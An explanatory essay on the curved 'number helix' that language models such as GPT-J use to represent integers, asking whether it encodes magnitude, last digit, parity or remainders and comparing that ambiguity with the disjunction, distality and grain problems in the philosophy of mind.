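# Which variable does a curved activation manifold encode?

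## What is a number helix, and what does it mean to say it encodes something?

A number helix is a curve that appears inside some language models when they process numbers. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. It turns each whole number in its input into a list of several thousand values, which one can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and computes with such lists. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that in three mid-sized models the points for the numbers 0 to 99 lie near a curve that advances steadily in one direction while it circles in several others. They called it a generalized helix. It has four circles, while an ordinary helix, such as the thread of a screw, has one.

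A number helix's shape is fairly easy to describe, but it is much less clear what the helix encodes. There is some case for saying it encodes how large a number is, whether it is odd, or what its last digit is.

### Activations, probes and interventions

Kantamneni and Tegmark worked mainly on GPT-J, a model with six billion adjustable parameters. Like most current language models, GPT-J is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through 28 layers of computation. The activation for a token at a given layer is the vector, or ordered list, of 4,096 values that GPT-J computes there. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running total is the residual stream.

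An activation manifold is a curve or surface on which the activations for a family of inputs lie. Before the number helix was found, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reported that the days of the week and the months of the year lie in order around circles in the activations of two other language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

Researchers in this area often use probes and interventions. A probe is a simple model trained to predict some property of the input from the activations alone. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the popularity of probes to studies that asked whether one could extract properties such as sentence length or syntactic category from a layer. An intervention changes the activations while the network is running, so that the researcher can see how the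 output changes. The most common kind, patching, copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another.

### How the helix came to light

Without a helix in mind, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the whole numbers from 0 to 360 and collected the residual stream after layer 0, the first layer. They used this range because GPT-J reads each whole number up to 361 as a single token. They then applied a Fourier transform, which breaks the values of each activation entry across the numbers into waves and measures the strength of each wave. A wave's period is how far the number must increase before the wave repeats. Averaged over all the entries, the spectrum had sharp peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, and considerable strength at long periods.

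A period of 10 gives 7, 17 and 27 the same value, as expected of something that follows the last digit. A period of 2 separates even numbers from odd ones.

The peak at period 2 appears when the transform covers 360 numbers and vanishes when it covers 361. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this sensitivity a limitation of an analysis they regard as preliminary. Part of the reason is probably that a transform over N numbers measures only frequencies that are whole multiples of 1/N, and when N is odd, none of these is exactly 1/2, the frequency of period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept the period because later tests that intervened on the model found that it plays a role in how the model adds.

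Waves alone do not capture a number's size. To look for a representation of size, Kantamneni and Tegmark used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations spread out most. Over the whole range from 0 to 360, the position of a number along this direction jumps abruptly at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. From 0 to 99, the position is close to a straight-line function of the number. The distance between two activations also grows with the difference between their numbers. This growth is proportional among the single digits, but slower over the full two-digit range, where it has a visible ripple of period 10.

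### The formula

To capture the line and the waves together, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the activation for a number is approximately

h = C · B(a)ᵀ

where

B(a) = ( a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) ).

Here a is the number and h is the residual stream on that number's token just before a given layer. B(a) is a row of nine values computed from a alone: the number itself, then a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The raised T turns the row into a column for the multiplication. C is a matrix with nine columns, each of which is a direction in GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional space. The formula builds the activation for a number by multiplying each column of C by the matching entry of B(a) and adding the results. A cosine and sine of the same period, together with their two columns, make up one Fourier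 feature. As the number grows, the activation moves around a circle in the plane that those two columns span.

At each layer, Kantamneni and Tegmark compressed the activations for the numbers 0 to 99 to 100 dimensions, used linear regression to find the matrix that best maps B(a) onto them, and converted that matrix back to the full space to get C. Regression finds C from the model's activations, but people choose the entries of B.

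The number 37 has a definite place on each component.

| Component | Value for 37 | Position | Other numbers from 0 to 99 in the same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 37 | 37 steps along a line | none |
| Period 2 | cosine −1, sine 0 | half a turn | every other odd number |
| Period 5 | cosine −0.81, sine 0.59 | 0.4 of a turn | 2, 7, 12 and so on to 97 |
| Period 10 | cosine −0.31, sine −0.95 | 0.7 of a turn | 7, 17, 27 and so on to 97 |
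| Period 100 | cosine −0.68, sine 0.73 | 0.37 of a turn | none |

These are the ideal positions, and GPT-J's real activations only approximate them. The sine of period 2 is zero for every whole number, so the "circle" of period 2 is really a pair of points, one for the even numbers and one for the odd. Consistent with this, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the fitted column for that sine had negligible size. The other columns of C are nearly at right angles to each other, except that the sine of period 100 overlaps with the linear direction. Both of those components change slowly over the range from 0 to 99, so "size" and "position on the longest circle" are less cleanly separated than they appear in the formula.

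They also checked that the curve holds for numbers left out of the fit. They fitted the circle of period 100 without the numbers ending in 3, then placed 3, 13 and so on up to 93 in the same plane. Each landed roughly where its size would put it, with 93 between 89 and 95.

### An assumption inside the fit

The periods 2, 5 and 10 came from peaks in the spectrum. Kantamneni and Tegmark were wary of long periods, but kept 100 partly for its strength and partly by "applying the inductive bias that our number system is base 10". In a blog post about the work, Subhash Kantamneni gives a slightly different reason, that language models are trained mostly on base-10 numbers. Either way, they built an assumption about what the model should be tracking into the formula before fitting it.

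The spectrum alone could not have supplied the period of 100, because a Fourier transform over 360 numbers measures only periods of 360, 180, 120, 90 and so on. Another researcher could have looked at the same long-period strength and chosen a different period, or treated it all as a bent version of the linear component.

The choice of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 still has decent support from a separate measurement. When Kantamneni and Tegmark later examined the neurons that matter most for addition in GPT-J, they found that the same four periods were the most common in the neurons' inputs. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Llama models, had success with probes for a longer list of periods: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All six divide 100, so they are also periods that base 10 would suggest looking for.

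At least the three short periods also appear in models other than GPT-J. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, including several that are not transformers, and in older word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for words. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) report that different families of models develop wave-like number representations so similar that they are largely interchangeable. Any question about what the helix means therefore applies to a large class of systems.

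### Three meanings of "encodes"

People say that the helix encodes a number's magnitude, or its last digit, and the verb can carry at least three different claims.

In the weakest sense, a helix encodes a variable if someone with access to the activation can recover the variable. For example, an observer who knows C can use the activation for 37 to calculate the angle on the circle of period 10 and read off a 7. Philosophers and neuroscientists usually say that one thing carries information about another when its state reduces uncertainty about the other. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes carrying information one of four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent something. This condition alone is very easy to meet. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine throwing block letters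 into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might decode the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Recoverability also doesn't determine what a state represents. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, so if information were all that mattered, it would represent all three at once.

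A second claim is that the activations are laid out in an order that follows the variable. Suppose GPT-J had given each number from 0 to 99 a random point in its space. A lookup table with a hundred entries would still recover every last digit, but the points would not be ordered by last digit or by size. On the actual helix, numbers with the same last digit sit together on the circle of period 10, and larger numbers sit further along the line. Baker and colleagues discuss a related idea, usable format, which means that later parts of a system could use the information without much further processing. An orderly layout is one common way to achieve this, but their notion is broader and depends on what one assumes those later parts can do.

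The strongest claim is that the model uses the activation as that variable, meaning that its later computation depends on the activation in a way that makes sense only if the activation stands for, say, magnitude or the last digit. Yetman's remaining three conditions concern this claim. His map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. It represents the streets because he uses it to find his way around them, and nothing he does with it has to do with ink. Using the map to soak up spilled milk would not count as using it as a representation.

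*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that the information probes can recover from a network's activations may differ from the information the network uses. It tested image-processing networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens that cover the objects, but patching those tokens no longer changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, patching the same kind of token flipped the answer, although probes found little there about the count. A probe's success or failure is therefore poor evidence of whether the network uses a state.

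Kantamneni and Tegmark have all three kinds of evidence for the helix, including interventions which indicate that GPT-J relies on the curve when it adds. But showing that a model relies on a curve does not establish which variable the model uses the curve to represent.

This gap is easy to miss because, as Yetman notes, machine-learning researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for the thing that represents and sometimes for what it represents. Here, the statement that GPT-J has a Fourier feature of period 10 is about a pair of directions in its activations. It is a further claim that the pair represents the last digit. Formal definitions don't settle which variable is represented either. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function from inputs to vectors, and their example is the function that takes a number token to its integer value. The functions that take the token to its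 last digit, or to 0 or 1 according to parity, meet the definition equally well.

When GPT-J processes 37, its activation is near one point on the helix. That point might stand for the quantity thirty-seven, a final digit of 7, oddness, a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, or several of these together. Which of them does the curve encode, and does anything about the model make only one answer right?

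## Why do several variables fit the same curve?

The four readings of the activation for 37 are rival ascriptions, meaning different claims about what the same activation manifold encodes. Some of the disagreement follows from arithmetic, and no further data could remove it. Some arises because researchers have tested only a narrow range of numbers, and some because there are many ways to put a coordinate on a curve.

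### Distinct points make every variable recoverable

If each number from 0 to 99 has its own activation, a lookup table can recover the last digit or anything else that depends on the number. The row for 37 could hold "odd", "7", "prime", or the place of "thirty-seven" in an alphabetical list of number names. Such a table can recover any of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to sort the hundred numbers into two labelled groups.

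It is safe to assume that different inputs produce different activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that if a transformer's parameters come from a continuous probability distribution, the probability that two different inputs produce the same vector at the last token is zero. On the helix, the linear component alone gives each of the hundred numbers a different position.

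Mutual information measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about a variable. If the numbers from 0 to 99 are equally likely, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about parity, 3.32 bits about the last digit and 6.64 bits about the number itself. Knowing the activation removes all of the uncertainty in each case. The alphabetical place of a number's name also has 6.64 bits, as does any other scheme that gives each number a different label, so choosing the variable with the most bits would not single out the number itself.

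Noise makes little difference here. If a decoder gets the number wrong 5% of the time, it can still report parity with an error rate of 5% or less, because it gets the parity wrong only when it gets the number wrong.

A linear probe, the usual choice of stricter decoder, can only compute a weighted sum of the activation's entries, but it can still fit many variables. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 entries and there are only 100 numbers, so some weighted sum will fit any labels, even random ones, unless the points happen to line up in a special way. The restriction matters only when the probe has to predict labels for numbers outside its training set. Even a variable that passes that test may play no part in the model's answers. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) could read out a wave of period 10 in models that keep a count, but rotating the wave almost never changed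 the answer.

### A last digit of 7 is the same as "odd, remainder 2"

Among the ten possible last digits, only 7 is both odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Every other last digit also has its own combination of parity and remainder. This is a case of the Chinese remainder theorem: if two whole numbers have no common factor above 1, the remainders after dividing by each of them fix the remainder after dividing by their product, and the other way round. Writing p for n mod 2 and q for n mod 5, one can recover the last digit as

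n mod 10 = (5p + 6q) mod 10.

For 37, p is 1 and q is 2, so the formula gives 17 mod 10, which is 7.

The match between last digits and pairs also holds under addition and multiplication. To add 37 and 48, a system could add the last digits, 7 and 8, and keep the 5 from 15. It could instead add the parities, 1 and 0, to get 1, and add the remainders after division by 5, which are 2 and 3, to get 5, which leaves remainder 0. An odd number with remainder 0 has a last digit of 5, so both methods give the same result. Multiplication works the same way, so a system that calculates with last digits and one that calculates with pairs would get the same last digit for every sum and product.

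This depends on 10 being the product of two coprime factors, 2 and 5. Base 15 also splits this way, into 3 and 5, but base 16 doesn't because all its factors are powers of 2. When Fu and colleagues trained models on addition in these bases, probes could recover the remainders modulo these factors in bases 10 and 15, but did no better than chance in base 16.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) studies a small, two-layer transformer that learned to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. In the model's final layer, the ten digits sit at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form a parallel one, with each digit opposite the one that differs from it by 5, so 7 is across from 2. We can identify a corner exactly by its digit n, or by the parity of n, which gives the pentagon, together with n mod 5, which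 gives the position on it. The two descriptions are therefore equivalent, and both fit the prism.

The helix is more redundant than the prism. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes a number by its remainder on each circle, which for 37 gives 1, 2, 7 and 37. The last remainder determines the others, so the list could be shortened to that one without losing information.

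Goodfire considers it something of an open question why a model would then have the smaller circles, but guesses that large circles are imprecise. On an ideal circle of period 100, 36 and 37 are only 3.6 degrees apart, but on the circle of period 2 they are half a turn apart. If that is right, the circles may work like the hands of a clock. The exact angle of the hour hand already fixes the minutes, and the minute hand makes them easy to read. One could say that the minute hand represents a separate variable, minutes past the hour, or that both hands together represent the time.

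### A code for digits contains a wave for parity

A Fourier peak at period 2 can appear in a code that doesn't represent parity separately, so the peak alone doesn't show that a model tracks parity.

Suppose there are ten units, one for each last digit. Each unit is 1 when the number ends in its digit and 0 otherwise, so 37 switches on only the unit for 7. A unit's Fourier transform at frequency f assigns each number n from 0 to 99 an arrow at an angle of f × n turns, scales the arrow by the unit's value at n, and adds up the arrows. The unit for 7 is 1 only at 7, 17, 27, ..., 97, which leaves ten arrows, each rotated 10f turns from the one before.

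If 10f is a whole number, all ten arrows point the same way and their lengths add up. At every other frequency the transform measures, they spread evenly around the circle and cancel. The unit for 7 therefore has equal strength at the frequencies 0, 1/10, 2/10, ..., 9/10, and none at the others. The other nine units are shifted copies of this one, so their angles differ but their strengths are the same.

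Frequency 0 is only the average. The frequencies above 1/2 mirror those below it. For example, at whole numbers, a wave of frequency 9/10 is the same as a wave of frequency 1/10 running backwards. That leaves 1/10, 2/10, 3/10, 4/10 and 5/10, so a pure digit code has equal peaks at periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2.

Running the derivation the other way shows what the period-2 wave does. With m = n − 7, the value of the unit for 7 is

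[1 + 2cos(2πm/10) + 2cos(2πm/5) + 2cos(6πm/10) + 2cos(2πm/2.5) + cos(πm)] / 10.

For n = 37, every cosine equals 1 and the total is 10/10, or 1. For n = 38, the terms in the bracket are 1, 1.62, 0.62, −0.62, −1.62 and −1, which add up to 0. The last term is the period-2 wave, which separates odd from even. Without it, the unit would equal 0.9 for 37 and 0.1 for 38, so a digit unit needs this wave to be exact.

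Other codes produce different patterns of peaks. The table gives the strength at each period for four simple ones, scaled so that the pure digit code scores 1.

| Code | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 10/3 | Period 2.5 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten on/off units, one per last digit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two on/off units for parity and five for n mod 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| One circle (radius 1) with a full turn every ten numbers | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
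| One on/off unit for multiples of 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A missing peak at period 10/3 or 2.5, or peaks of clearly unequal height, would count against ten equal digit units. A peak at period 10 would count against a code with only separate units for parity and n mod 5. Equal peaks at all five periods would not establish a complete digit code, because a single unit that marks multiples of 10 also produces them.

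Published spectra do not match the pure digit code. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) took the Fourier transform of the vectors that GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, assigns to number tokens. They found outlying peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The layer outputs of GPT-2-XL and another model, Phi-2, had peaks near the same four periods. None of these lists includes the period 10/3, though it might be present weakly, since Zhou and colleagues label only the ten strongest short-period components in their plots of layer outputs.

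GPT-J is further from having ten equal digit units. Kantamneni and Tegmark name only 2, 5 and 10 as its short-period peaks, and they found that the columns of their fitted matrix C grow roughly with the period, whereas ten equal units would make the columns for periods 5 and 10 the same size.

These models may still encode the last digit. The prediction of equal peaks assumes that any two digits are equally unlike each other. If 7 is closer to 8 than to 2, the peaks at long periods are higher and those at short periods are lower. Any activation that depends only on the last digit has peaks only at the five periods in the table, and these peaks can have any relative heights. Fu and colleagues prove a general version of this. The spread among the average activations for the ten last digits equals the total power at the frequencies 1/10 to 9/10, divided by the number of numbers. The power at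 5/10 is due to parity, the power at 2/10, 4/10, 6/10 and 8/10 is due to n mod 5, and the rest is not due to either alone.

A decoder can also identify the digit when some peaks are missing. With only the constant and the waves of periods 10, 5 and 2 in the formula above, the unit for 7 scores 0.6 on 37 and at most 0.22 on numbers that end in any other digit. On an ideal helix, a decoder that picks the highest of the ten digit scores would never make an error.

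### Whole numbers leave gaps

Whole numbers occupy only two points on the circle of period 2, so Bai and colleagues write the circle as a single column that alternates between +1 and −1. The number 37.5 would distinguish position on the circle from parity, because it lies a quarter turn from both points but is neither odd nor even. GPT-J is of little help in testing this, because it would receive 37.5 as several tokens.

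The same gaps affect the other circles. A wave of period 10 moves 36 degrees with each whole number. A wave of period 10/9 moves 324 degrees, which ends in the same place as moving 36 degrees backwards. The activations for whole numbers therefore fit both waves equally well. Calling the feature "period 10" follows the convention of naming the slowest wave that fits the points.

### The tested range is short

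Two variables are coextensive when they agree on every case, either in the range tested or necessarily. The last digit of n is necessarily coextensive with the pair of parity and n mod 5. The number n and the remainder n mod 100 are equal from 0 to 99 and differ from 100 on. The helix fit stops at 99, so it can't distinguish them. The linear component should put 137 a hundred steps beyond 37 if it stands for size, and in the same place as 37 if it stands for n mod 100.

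The line also overlaps with the longest circle. From 0 to 99, n and the sine of period 100 have a correlation of about −0.78, so a regression can't cleanly separate their contributions. A sum of waves that each complete a whole number of cycles over 100 steps can reproduce any function on these hundred numbers, including the straight line, so "a line plus some circles" is one of many ways to decompose the curve.

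Testing larger numbers may not settle which variable the curve for 0 to 99 encodes, because GPT-J's activations jump at 100 along their main direction of variation. The activation for 137 may therefore lie on a different curve, in which case it would be weak evidence of what the first curve encodes.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* describes a case in which n and n mod 100 do differ. Llama-3.1-8B appears to answer "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14. When the researchers patched the state that carries this sum into an ordinary addition problem, the probabilities of 14 and 114 both rose, and 114 sometimes became more likely than 14. This would be expected if the patched state specified n mod 100 but not the hundreds digit. The paper suggests that the model never needs the hundreds digit for months because their sums are always small. Neither the inputs for this task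 nor the helix fit distinguishes n from n mod 100.

A description by decimal digits also fits the range closely. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B have a separate circle for each digit, so 37 would be a 7 on the units circle and a 3 on the tens circle. The units circle is the same as the Fourier feature of period 10. The tens circle puts 37 at 0.3 of a turn, and the circle of period 100 puts it at 0.37. The two positions never differ by more than 0.09 of a turn.

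But the tens circle puts 30 to 39 at one point and 40 at the next, whereas the circle of period 100 spaces the numbers evenly. Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that 93 falls between 89 and 95 fits the even spacing better, at least in GPT-J. Levy and Geva themselves allow that a model may hold several redundant representations of the same number, in which case both accounts could be right about different parts of the activation.

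### The coordinate on a curve is a choice

Even if all of these issues were settled in favour of size, one could still ask whether the curve encodes n or a rescaled version of it, such as u = log₁₀(n + 1), where the 1 is added because 0 has no logarithm. Replacing a by 10ᵘ − 1 in the helix formula gives the same hundred points, so anything true of the points remains true. For example, a patch that changes n from 37 to 52 also changes u from 1.58 to 1.72.

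The formula in terms of n is simpler, and most people would prefer it for that reason. That is reasonable, but it depends on which functions one considers simple, and someone who started with u would find n the more complicated variable. The preference comes from outside the data, as does Kantamneni and Tegmark's choice of period 100, which they based on people counting in base 10.

A proof from machine learning shows how general this freedom is. Independent component analysis recovers hidden variables, or sources, from measurements that mix them, assuming the sources are statistically independent. When the mixing is linear and at most one source has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the method can recover the sources up to their order and scale. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that independence alone no longer determines the sources when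 the mixing can be nonlinear.

Any two continuous measurements, x and y, can be turned into two independent variables by replacing x with its percentile among all the cases and y with its percentile among the cases that have the same x. This works whatever sources produced the measurements. Starting with y instead gives another independent pair, and there are infinitely many more, so independence alone can't identify the real sources.

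The other proof concerns disentanglement, which means learning, without labels, a representation in which each coordinate tracks one factor behind the data, such as an object's colour or position. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that this is impossible without assumptions about the models and the data. If two independent factors have standard Gaussian distributions, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes each new coordinate a mixture of both factors but leaves the pair's joint distribution unchanged. A model built on either pair can therefore generate the same data. For other distributions, one can stretch each factor into a Gaussian, rotate the pair, then undo the stretching.

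Further assumptions can restore a unique answer. On a single curve, it would be enough to assume that the encoded variable is spread evenly over its range. In an experiment that uses each number from 0 to 99 once, this assumption rules out the logarithm and leaves only n and its reversal, 99 − n, up to a change of units. But the numbers are evenly spread only because the experimenters chose them that way. Small numbers are far more common than large ones in ordinary text, so the same assumption applied there would give a different scale.

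The analogy with the helix is imperfect. In the two proofs, nobody observes the hidden variables, whereas researchers know that the input was 37 but not which function of 37 the activation represents. The proofs also start from the distribution of the data alone, but researchers who study a language model can look at what its later layers do with the activation. The proofs still count against any attempt to identify the encoded variable from the points on the curve alone.

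The table below compares the main ascriptions in pairs. Two ascriptions differ on a case if one gives it the same value as 37 and the other gives it a different value or no value.

| Rival ascriptions | Values for 37 | A case on which they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit; parity and n mod 5 together | 7; odd and 2 | none |
| Last digit; parity alone | 7; odd | 39 |
| Last digit; n mod 5 alone | 7; 2 | 32 |
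| The number itself; last digit | 37; 7 | 47 |
| The number itself; n mod 100 | 37; 37 | 137, but none from 0 to 99 |
| n mod 100; remainders for 2, 5, 10 and 100 together | 37; 1, 2, 7 and 37 | none |
| n mod 100; tens and units digits together | 37; 3 and 7 | none |
| n mod 100; tens digit alone | 37; 3 | 30 |
| Parity; position on a circle of period 2 | odd; half a turn | 37.5, but no whole number |
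| The number itself; its logarithm, log₁₀(n + 1) | 37; 1.58 | none |

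## Is this the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind?

Philosophers of mind met a similar difficulty around 1980, when several of them tried to explain what a thought is about in terms of its causes. They wanted to avoid words like "means" or "about" in the explanation, since using them would assume what it was supposed to explain. But most mental states have many possible causes, and it proved hard to say why only some of them should count.

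The disjunction problem is the best known of several closely related forms of this difficulty. Each has a counterpart in the helix, and one counterpart is harder than the original problem.

### A horse, or a cow on a dark night

On the simplest causal theory, a mental state means whatever causes it. Suppose seeing a horse causes a certain state in a woman's brain, and one dark night a cow causes the same state. We would normally say she mistook the cow for a horse, which requires the state to mean "horse". But if the state means whatever causes it, it means "horse or cow on a dark night", and she has made no mistake.

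The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) that causal theories favour the broader reading. If a state represents whatever it correlates with best, it represents "horse or cow on a dark night" rather than "horse", because the broader reading also covers the occasions when a cow caused the state. This is called the disjunction problem because logicians call an either-or statement a disjunction.

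Looking only at a period when no cows were around doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state gets its meaning during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that only the right things set it off. Fodor replied that a cow on a dark night would have set off the state during that period too, if one had turned up, so the lessons tied the state to the whole disjunction. The same reply applies to a helix fitted only to the numbers from 0 to 99, because how the activation would respond to 137 bears on what it encodes, even if nobody tries 137.

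The closest counterpart in the helix is the circle of period 10. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 all put GPT-J's activation at about 0.7 of a turn, just as horses and cows set off one state in the woman's brain. But horses and cows on dark nights share little except how they look to her, while 7, 17 and 27 share a last digit, which matters for addition. Few people would therefore say that this position means "seven" and that 17 and 27 produce it by mistake.

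Correlation alone doesn't capture this difference. Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* examines eight rules that assign content from probabilities and causal relations. One of them gives a state the content whose probability the state raises most. Suppose the numbers from 0 to 99 are equally likely and the activation is at 0.7 of a turn. The probability that the number ends in 7 rises from 0.1 to 1, a gain of 0.9. The gain is 0.8 for "remainder 2 when divided by 5", 0.5 for "odd" and 0.09 for "the number is 7". If we measure the rise by subtraction, the rule selects the last digit.

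Suppose horses are present 5% of the time and cows on dark nights 2% of the time, and horses account for nine in ten occurrences of the woman's state. The gain is 0.85 for "horse" and 0.93 for "horse or cow on a dark night". The rule therefore selects the disjunction, as it does for the circle, but most people want that answer only for the circle.

The answer also depends on how much of the activation one considers. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that represents, from its content. If the vehicle is only the position on the circle of period 10, then 7, 17 and eight other numbers from 0 to 99 produce the same vehicle. If it is the whole activation, 7 and 17 produce different vehicles, so there is no disjunction between them.

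An exact activation vector almost certainly has only one possible cause, the whole text up to that token, because different inputs give different vectors. A rule that assigns content by best correlation would then make the activation on "37" in "the shop sold 37" mean that entire phrase. To avoid this, researchers have to group activations into types before asking what a type means, and a researcher who groups them by last digit has already partly decided the answer.

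### Why an answer must leave room for error

A theory of what thoughts mean can be rejected for making too few mistakes possible, because thoughts differ from natural signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives smoke as an example of a natural sign. If smoke in a forest means fire, in the sense that fire must be present whenever smoke is, then smoke there can't falsely mean fire. But people have false beliefs all the time, and a theory on which every belief means whatever caused it can't explain how.

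Some states may really have disjunctive contents. In a 1987 passage that Roche and Sober quote, Fodor required a theory of content to allow for two cases. In one, both A and B cause a symbol because the symbol means "A or B". In the other, the symbol means "A", and B causes it by mistake. Roche and Sober accept that a theory may imply that certain beliefs are never false, as long as it doesn't imply this of all beliefs.

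*Covariance II*, a book chapter on Fodor's theory, gives two reasons why mistakes can't be identified by their rarity. Some mistakes are systematic, as when someone regularly takes shrews for mice. And one can make any causal route reliable by describing the circumstances in enough detail, since whatever happened once would happen again if everything were the same.

For a language model, this second point is almost literally true. Apart from small rounding differences between computers, the same text always gives the same activations. Chance enters only when a program picks the next word from the model's probabilities. If GPT-J once misplaced a number on the helix, it would do so every time it received that text, and the activation would correlate perfectly with the circumstances of the mistake.

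### Which link in the chain?

Light bounces off a horse, forms an image on the retina and starts signals in the optic nerve, which lead to a mental state. The distality problem is to explain why that state is about the horse and not about the image or the signals. These candidates are earlier and later events in one causal chain, whereas those in the disjunction problem are different descriptions of what is present at one moment.

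Rules based on probability tend to pick the events nearest to the state in the causal chain. Suppose a horse produces a certain retinal image 80% of the time, the image produces the state 90% of the time, and nothing else produces the state. A horse then produces the state 72% of the time, so a rule that picks the cause most likely to produce the state would choose the image. Roche and Sober found that some of their rules could handle the disjunction problem and others the distality problem, but none of the eight rules or 240 combinations of them could handle both.

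The causal chain behind the helix might begin with a farmer who counts 37 sheep and types the characters 3 and 7. The tokenizer replaces them with a single entry from GPT-J's vocabulary. The network looks up the vector for that entry, and the first layer adds its output. The activation might represent the flock, the characters, the vocabulary entry or the quantity thirty-seven. Once the characters have become a single token, each later step follows exactly from the one before, so the probabilities don't even favour the link nearest the activation.

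Causal theories have trouble explaining how the helix could encode quantity. The number 37 can't cause anything, although a flock of 37 sheep can, and Roche and Sober's rules consider only contents that concern possible causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this difficulty with mathematics among the general objections to causal theories. Someone who thinks the helix encodes quantity therefore needs a theory that doesn't require the encoded thing to be a cause.

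In some texts, the same characters stand for a different quantity than usual. In base 8, the numeral 37 stands for thirty-one, because 3 × 8 + 7 = 31. If a text made the base clear, an activation that tracked the quantity would move from 0.7 to 0.1 of a turn on the circle of period 10, while one that tracked the characters would stay at 0.7. A move to 0.1 would still leave some doubt, because the activation might represent the characters used to write the number in base 10.

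In the month problem from *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Llama-3.1-8B appears to compute 14 on the way to "February", though neither the question nor the answer contains that numeral. This is some evidence that the state for the sum is not about characters in the text. But Llama is a different model from GPT-J, and the sum is computed rather than read from the input, so the activation on an input token such as "37" could still be about the characters.

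### The frog's fly and Quine's rabbit

A frog snaps at flies. The brain state that leads to the snap might mean "fly", "small dark thing" or "food". This is the problem of grain, or how finely to specify the content, because all three descriptions apply to the same insect at the same moment. It doesn't depend on a second cause or on the length of the causal chain. On a rival view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the frog could have evolved to locate black dots, and profited because flies look like black dots. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor calls the idea that the frog's evolutionary history settles the matter in favour of flies a "bold speculation".

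W. V. Quine described a harder case in 1960. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit parts". Pointing at more rabbits will never settle which meaning is right, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of one. Causal theories of mental content face the same difficulty, because whenever a rabbit sets off a mental state, undetached rabbit parts are there too.

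On the helix, the grain problem appears when one asks whether a position on the circle of period 10 means "ends in 7" or "odd, with remainder 2 when divided by 5". The two descriptions apply to exactly the same numbers, just as "fly" and "small dark thing" apply to the same objects in a pond where every small dark thing is a fly. But the frog's descriptions agree only because of what happens to be in the pond, and an experimenter could separate them by flicking a black pellet past the frog. No number could separate the other two, because any number that ends in 7 must be odd and leave remainder 2 when divided by 5.

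### Where the helix is harder

A better test can normally distinguish two things that a thought might be about. People once had no chemical test for telling jadeite from nephrite and called both minerals jade. A theory that relied on what triggered their thoughts of jade couldn't have determined which mineral the thoughts were about. A better test later distinguished the minerals, though it did not by itself settle what people had meant earlier. No test, however, could distinguish the last digit from the pair of remainders.

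Quine's case is closer to this one, but it isn't the same either. A rabbit is one thing with many parts, so the rival translations lead to different answers to "How many?" once the linguist knows which words mean "how many" and "the same". Quine replied that the linguist could also change the translation of those words to cancel the difference. With remainders, the corresponding adjustment is already part of the arithmetic, since every sum or product of last digits has an exact match among the pairs.

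The rule that compares gains in probability gives a tie between "ends in 7" and "odd, with remainder 2 when divided by 5", since both rise from 0.1 to 1. No change in how often each number occurs would break the tie. This is a problem for the rule if the two are different contents, but not if they are one content in two notations, like "7" and "VII".

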